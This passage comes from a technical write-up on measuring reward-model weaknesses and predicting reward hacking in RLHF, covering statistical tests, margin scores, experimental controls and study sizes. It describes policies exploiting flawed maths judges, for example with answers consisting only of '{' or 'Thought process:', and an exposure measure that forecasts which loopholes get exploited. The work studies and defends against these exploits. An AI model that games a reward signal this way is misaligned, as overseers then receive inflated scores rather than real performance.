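A small edit is also not always possible. For 30 of the 100 database queries, the rule had to add a clause that made the query return nothing, and in four Python programs it inserted a line that made the program fail. A team should report such fallbacks separately because they are easier to spot than small edits.

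### Checking the checker and the edits

A faulty checker can make a policy appear to exploit the judge when it hasn't. In a variant of the same experiment with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the share of maths answers that the judge attributed to itself rose from 84.9% to 88.0% during training, while measured correctness fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. Measured correctness fell because the policy had started writing its final answers in LaTeX, a format that the checker didn't accept.

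*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a smaller fault of the same kind. A checker for geometry problems marked "62°" wrong when the reference answer was "62", and fixing this changed 237 of 57,600 verdicts, all from wrong to right. Even a fault this small would make a policy seem to get worse if it began adding degree signs during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) argues more generally that training can teach a policy to exploit or dodge a checker's consistent faults, but not its random ones. A team should therefore read a sample of rejected answers from both the start and the end of training.

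The edits need checking too, especially when a language model makes them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a behaviour to an answer or removes it, then measures how the reward model's score changes. To keep the edits narrow, a language model first reads a pair of answers, confirms that the behaviour differs between them, and quotes the words that show it. The editor then changes only the text around those words.

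He et al. compared this method with a plain request for the same edit and with random edits, using 50 pairs. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated each edit from 1 (failed, or changed too much) to 10 (a clean minimal edit). The table gives each model's average rating, in that order.

| Method | Adding a behaviour | Removing a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random edit | 3.2 / 3.3 | 1.8 / 4.2 |
| Plain request | 9.4 / 9.4 | 8.0 / 8.4 |
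| Request with quoted words | 9.6 / 9.5 | 9.3 / 9.2 |

Quoting the words helped mainly with removal, which is harder because the behaviour may be spread through the answer. But GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits it was rating, and high average ratings can hide edits that change more than the intended behaviour. In one published example, it had to add a request for clarification to a poor answer about waves. It replaced an irrelevant question, "Are there water waves on the moon?", with the request, and the score rose by 2.47. Removing a similar request from a better answer lowered the score by only 0.31. Some of the larger change probably came from deleting the irrelevant question.

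Even a careful editor leaves traces of its own style. *RATE* (2024) therefore rewrites every answer twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of one with the original. Both texts then carry the editor's style. The estimated effects differed significantly from those based on single rewrites. For minimal pairs, this would mean having the same editor make a right answer wrong and then repair it, and using the repaired version as the right answer.

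Content-preserving edits need the opposite check, that the right answer is still right. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a collection of edits designed to mislead decision-making models, used three rounds of review by language models. The first was lenient. The second applied stricter rules to every edit that had fooled a model. An edit that failed the second round was dropped only if a language model from another company also rejected it in the third. The process kept 5,586 of 7,802 edits.

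Strict review of successful attacks alone can only lower the measured failure rate, so a team comparing reward models should also review a random sample of the other edits.

### Telling a systematic loss from noise

Adding a label or a paraphrase will change most scores a little. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these changes amount to a systematic loss. For each pair, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the better answer before and after the addition, then subtracts one from the other.

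Suppose six pairs lose 12, 8, 5, 9, −2 and 4 percentage points of confidence, where the negative number is a gain. The average loss is 6 points. If the change had no systematic effect, each loss could just as easily have been a gain of the same size, so every combination of plus and minus signs would be equally likely. Only two of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations have an average of 6 or more, the observed one and the one with all six numbers positive. The p-value is 2/64, or about 3%.

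Now suppose the losses are 40, −6, 3, −5, 6 and −2. The average is again 6 points, but nearly all of it comes from one pair. Here, 21 of the 64 combinations have an average at least as high, so the p-value is 33%, and the 6-point average is convincing only in the first case.

With hundreds of pairs there are far too many combinations to list, so Zang and colleagues draw B of them at random. If c of these do at least as well as the observed data, then

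p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 keeps the test's p-value above zero. Zang and colleagues prefer this method to an ordinary t-test because the changes in confidence are often far from normally distributed.

A large enough set of pairs will make even a trivial loss statistically significant, so they also calculate an effect size, the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. It is 1.24 in the first example and 0.35 in the second. A reward model fails only if the loss is significant and the effect size exceeds a limit the user chose. The average loss is worth reporting too, because a loss of one point on every pair would have a huge effect size but do little harm.

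On RM-Bench's chat pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's confidence fell significantly when synonyms replaced key words (effect size 0.45) and when the answers were in another language (0.55). Its high accuracy on the same benchmark did not reveal these drops. However, a reward model that only guesses would pass this test easily because it has no confidence to lose, so the test can supplement accuracy but not replace it.

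Testing many reward models against many changes also produces false alarms. Testing 26 reward models against ten changes takes 260 tests, and about 13 would be significant at the 5% level even if no change had any effect. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that false alarms make up only a small share of the reported failures.

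They also checked whether the result predicts training outcomes. They chose five reward models with small losses and five with large ones. With each, they used PPO to train two policies from the same Llama 3 8B model, one on clean prompts and one on prompts with the changes added. The larger the reward model's loss, the less often GPT-5 preferred the answers of the policy trained on changed prompts (rank correlation −0.881). Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a correlation look stronger than it would be in an ordinary sample. They also measured final quality in noisy conditions compared with clean ones, not exploitation.

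### Three scores for each reward model

The simplest score is minimal-pair accuracy. One hundred pairs are enough to show that a reward model is good but too few to rank similar models, because at 95% accuracy the standard error is 2.2 points. With 1,000 pairs, it falls to 0.7 points.

Accuracy ignores the size of the lead, and raw leads are not comparable between reward models. As Razin and colleagues note, multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c² without changing any ranking. The second score therefore divides the lead by the ordinary spread of scores:

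relative margin = (score of right answer − score of wrong answer) / (standard deviation of scores over the policy's answers to that prompt)

Suppose reward model A scores right answers 0.5 higher than wrong ones, and its scores for ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.25. For reward model B, the lead is 2 and the standard deviation is 4. B's lead is four times as large, but its relative margin, the lead divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5, compared with 2 for A. With B, ordinary differences in length or tone can easily affect the score more than the error does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also standardises scores before comparing reward models, and warns that averages miss differences among the highest-scoring answers, so it would make sense to report the relative margin separately for pairs made from those answers.

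The third score is based on contrast consistency. Each set contains a right answer and a wrong answer, each with and without a neutral label. A set passes only if both versions of the right answer outscore both versions of the wrong one. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong answer | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The reward model ranks both same-style pairs correctly, with 2.0 above 1.5 and 1.2 above 0.7. But it scores the labelled right answer (1.2) below the unlabelled wrong one (1.5), so the set fails. Averaging all four comparisons would give 75% and hide the cause of the failure. Evaluations should therefore report same-style and crossed-style accuracy separately, here as 100% and 50%. A label is a weak cue, so the crossed pairs should also use stronger ones, such as extra length, up to the most the policy could plausibly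 add.

### Weighting each weakness by how often the policy shows it

A reward model's worst mistake does no harm if the policy never writes the answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this idea to forecast exploitation, and recorded their forecast before training. They studied language models that judge maths answers against a reference. Some of these judges accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get the pattern's *exposure*.

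For example, if 2% of answers show a pattern and the judge accepts half of them, a step with 256 answers rewards the pattern about 2.6 times. If only 0.3% of answers show a pattern but the judge always accepts it, the same step rewards it about 0.8 times.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO against seven judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. The policy did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

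Ordinary accuracy did not help predict exploitation. With the same starting policies and hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Exposure predicted which patterns a policy would exploit with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.379 for accuracy. This comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage because accuracy has the same value for every pattern in a run.

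Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns during fine-tuning, because the original policy almost never wrote them (19 times in about 175,000 answers). The study also covers only one small policy and crude exploits. But the same weighting could apply to minimal pairs. A team could sort the policy's natural mistakes into types, such as arithmetic slips or misread conditions, and weight the reward model's failures on each type of edit by how often the policy makes that type of mistake.

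### A fair contest between the two predictors

If minimal pairs made from the policy's own answers predict exploitation better than RewardBench does, the reason might be that the pairs are minimal, or that they come from the right policy and prompts. To separate these explanations, a study needs a third test that pairs unedited correct answers with unedited incorrect ones, using the same policy and prompts. If that test predicts exploitation as well as the minimal pairs do, there is no need to edit answers to make minimal pairs.

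The outcome should be the drop in true reward from its peak during optimisation to its value at the end. Noise can inflate the measured peak, so the team should locate the peak with half of the test prompts and measure the drop with the other half. Only the reward model should differ between runs.

| Hold constant | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | A reward model may look unsafe only because its policy already had a bad habit |
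| Optimiser and its settings | A different learning rate or number of answers per prompt changes when exploitation begins |
| Amount of optimisation | A reward model that teaches slowly looks safe because the policy has hardly moved |
| Prompts and their order | Hard prompts can bring out exploitation that easy ones don't |
| Scale of the scores | Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty |

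The choice of prompts can have a large effect on exploitation. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on hard problems but not on easy ones, and they never saw the reverse. GRPO gives a rewarded answer more credit when few others in its group are rewarded. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much credit on hard problems.

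To account for the amount of optimisation, it is more informative to measure true reward at several fixed KL distances than after a fixed number of steps. KL distance is a poor measure for comparing different optimisers, but here the optimiser is always the same. The team should also write down its predictions before training begins, as Lyu and colleagues did, so that it can't choose the most flattering score afterwards.

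### How many reward models a study needs

The number of reward models determines how precisely a study can estimate a correlation, however many pairs each one judges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = 3 + (2.80 / arctanh(r))²

reward models, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). A correlation of 0.5 requires 29 reward models, 0.3 requires 85 and 0.7 requires 14. The studies that trained policies with reinforcement learning used between four and 17.

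Showing that one predictor beats another is harder, because it requires comparing their correlations directly. A common mistake is to conclude that two correlations differ because only one is significant. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, explain why this is wrong and provide free software for the direct comparison. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, illustrates the problem with 120 observations, where a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not.

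The Dunn-Clark test, one of ten that García‐Pérez compared, leads to the formula

n = 3 + 2.80² × (2 − 2c) / (arctanh(r₁) − arctanh(r₂))²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two predictors' correlations with exploitability. The term c allows for the fact that both predictors describe the same reward models. If the predictors correlate with each other at r₁₂, then

c = [r₁₂(1 − r₁² − r₂²) − ½r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂²)] / [(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

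| True correlations with exploitability | Reward models needed if r₁₂ = 0.5 | If r₁₂ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 157 | 66 |
| 0.55 and 0.21 | 56 | 24 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 107 | 47 |

The middle row uses the correlations from the RM-Bench study, which had four reward models. These calculations assume roughly normal data, and none of the tests that García‐Pérez examined was robust to every departure from normality. Exploitability is unlikely to be normal if most reward models lose little and a few collapse, so a team should also check the result with a rank correlation. Ten versions of one reward model probably share the same biases, so they shouldn't be counted as ten independent models.

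Randomness between training runs further increases the number of reward models needed. Deng and colleagues ran each of their main target recipes ten times because the onset of hacking varied so much. If half of the variation in measured exploitability comes from this randomness, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35, and detecting it would take 61 reward models with one run each. Averaging three runs per reward model would reduce that to 40 reward models but require 120 runs. If suitable reward models are available, adding more of them is a better use of computing time than repeating runs.

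The compute required is manageable for small policies. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took an average of 4.8 hours on a single GPU, so 61 runs would need about 290 GPU-hours and 157 would need about 750. Best-of-N needs even less compute because every reward model can score the same pool of answers. Malik and colleagues have already compared 113 reward models with best-of-N, enough for five of the six cases in the table.
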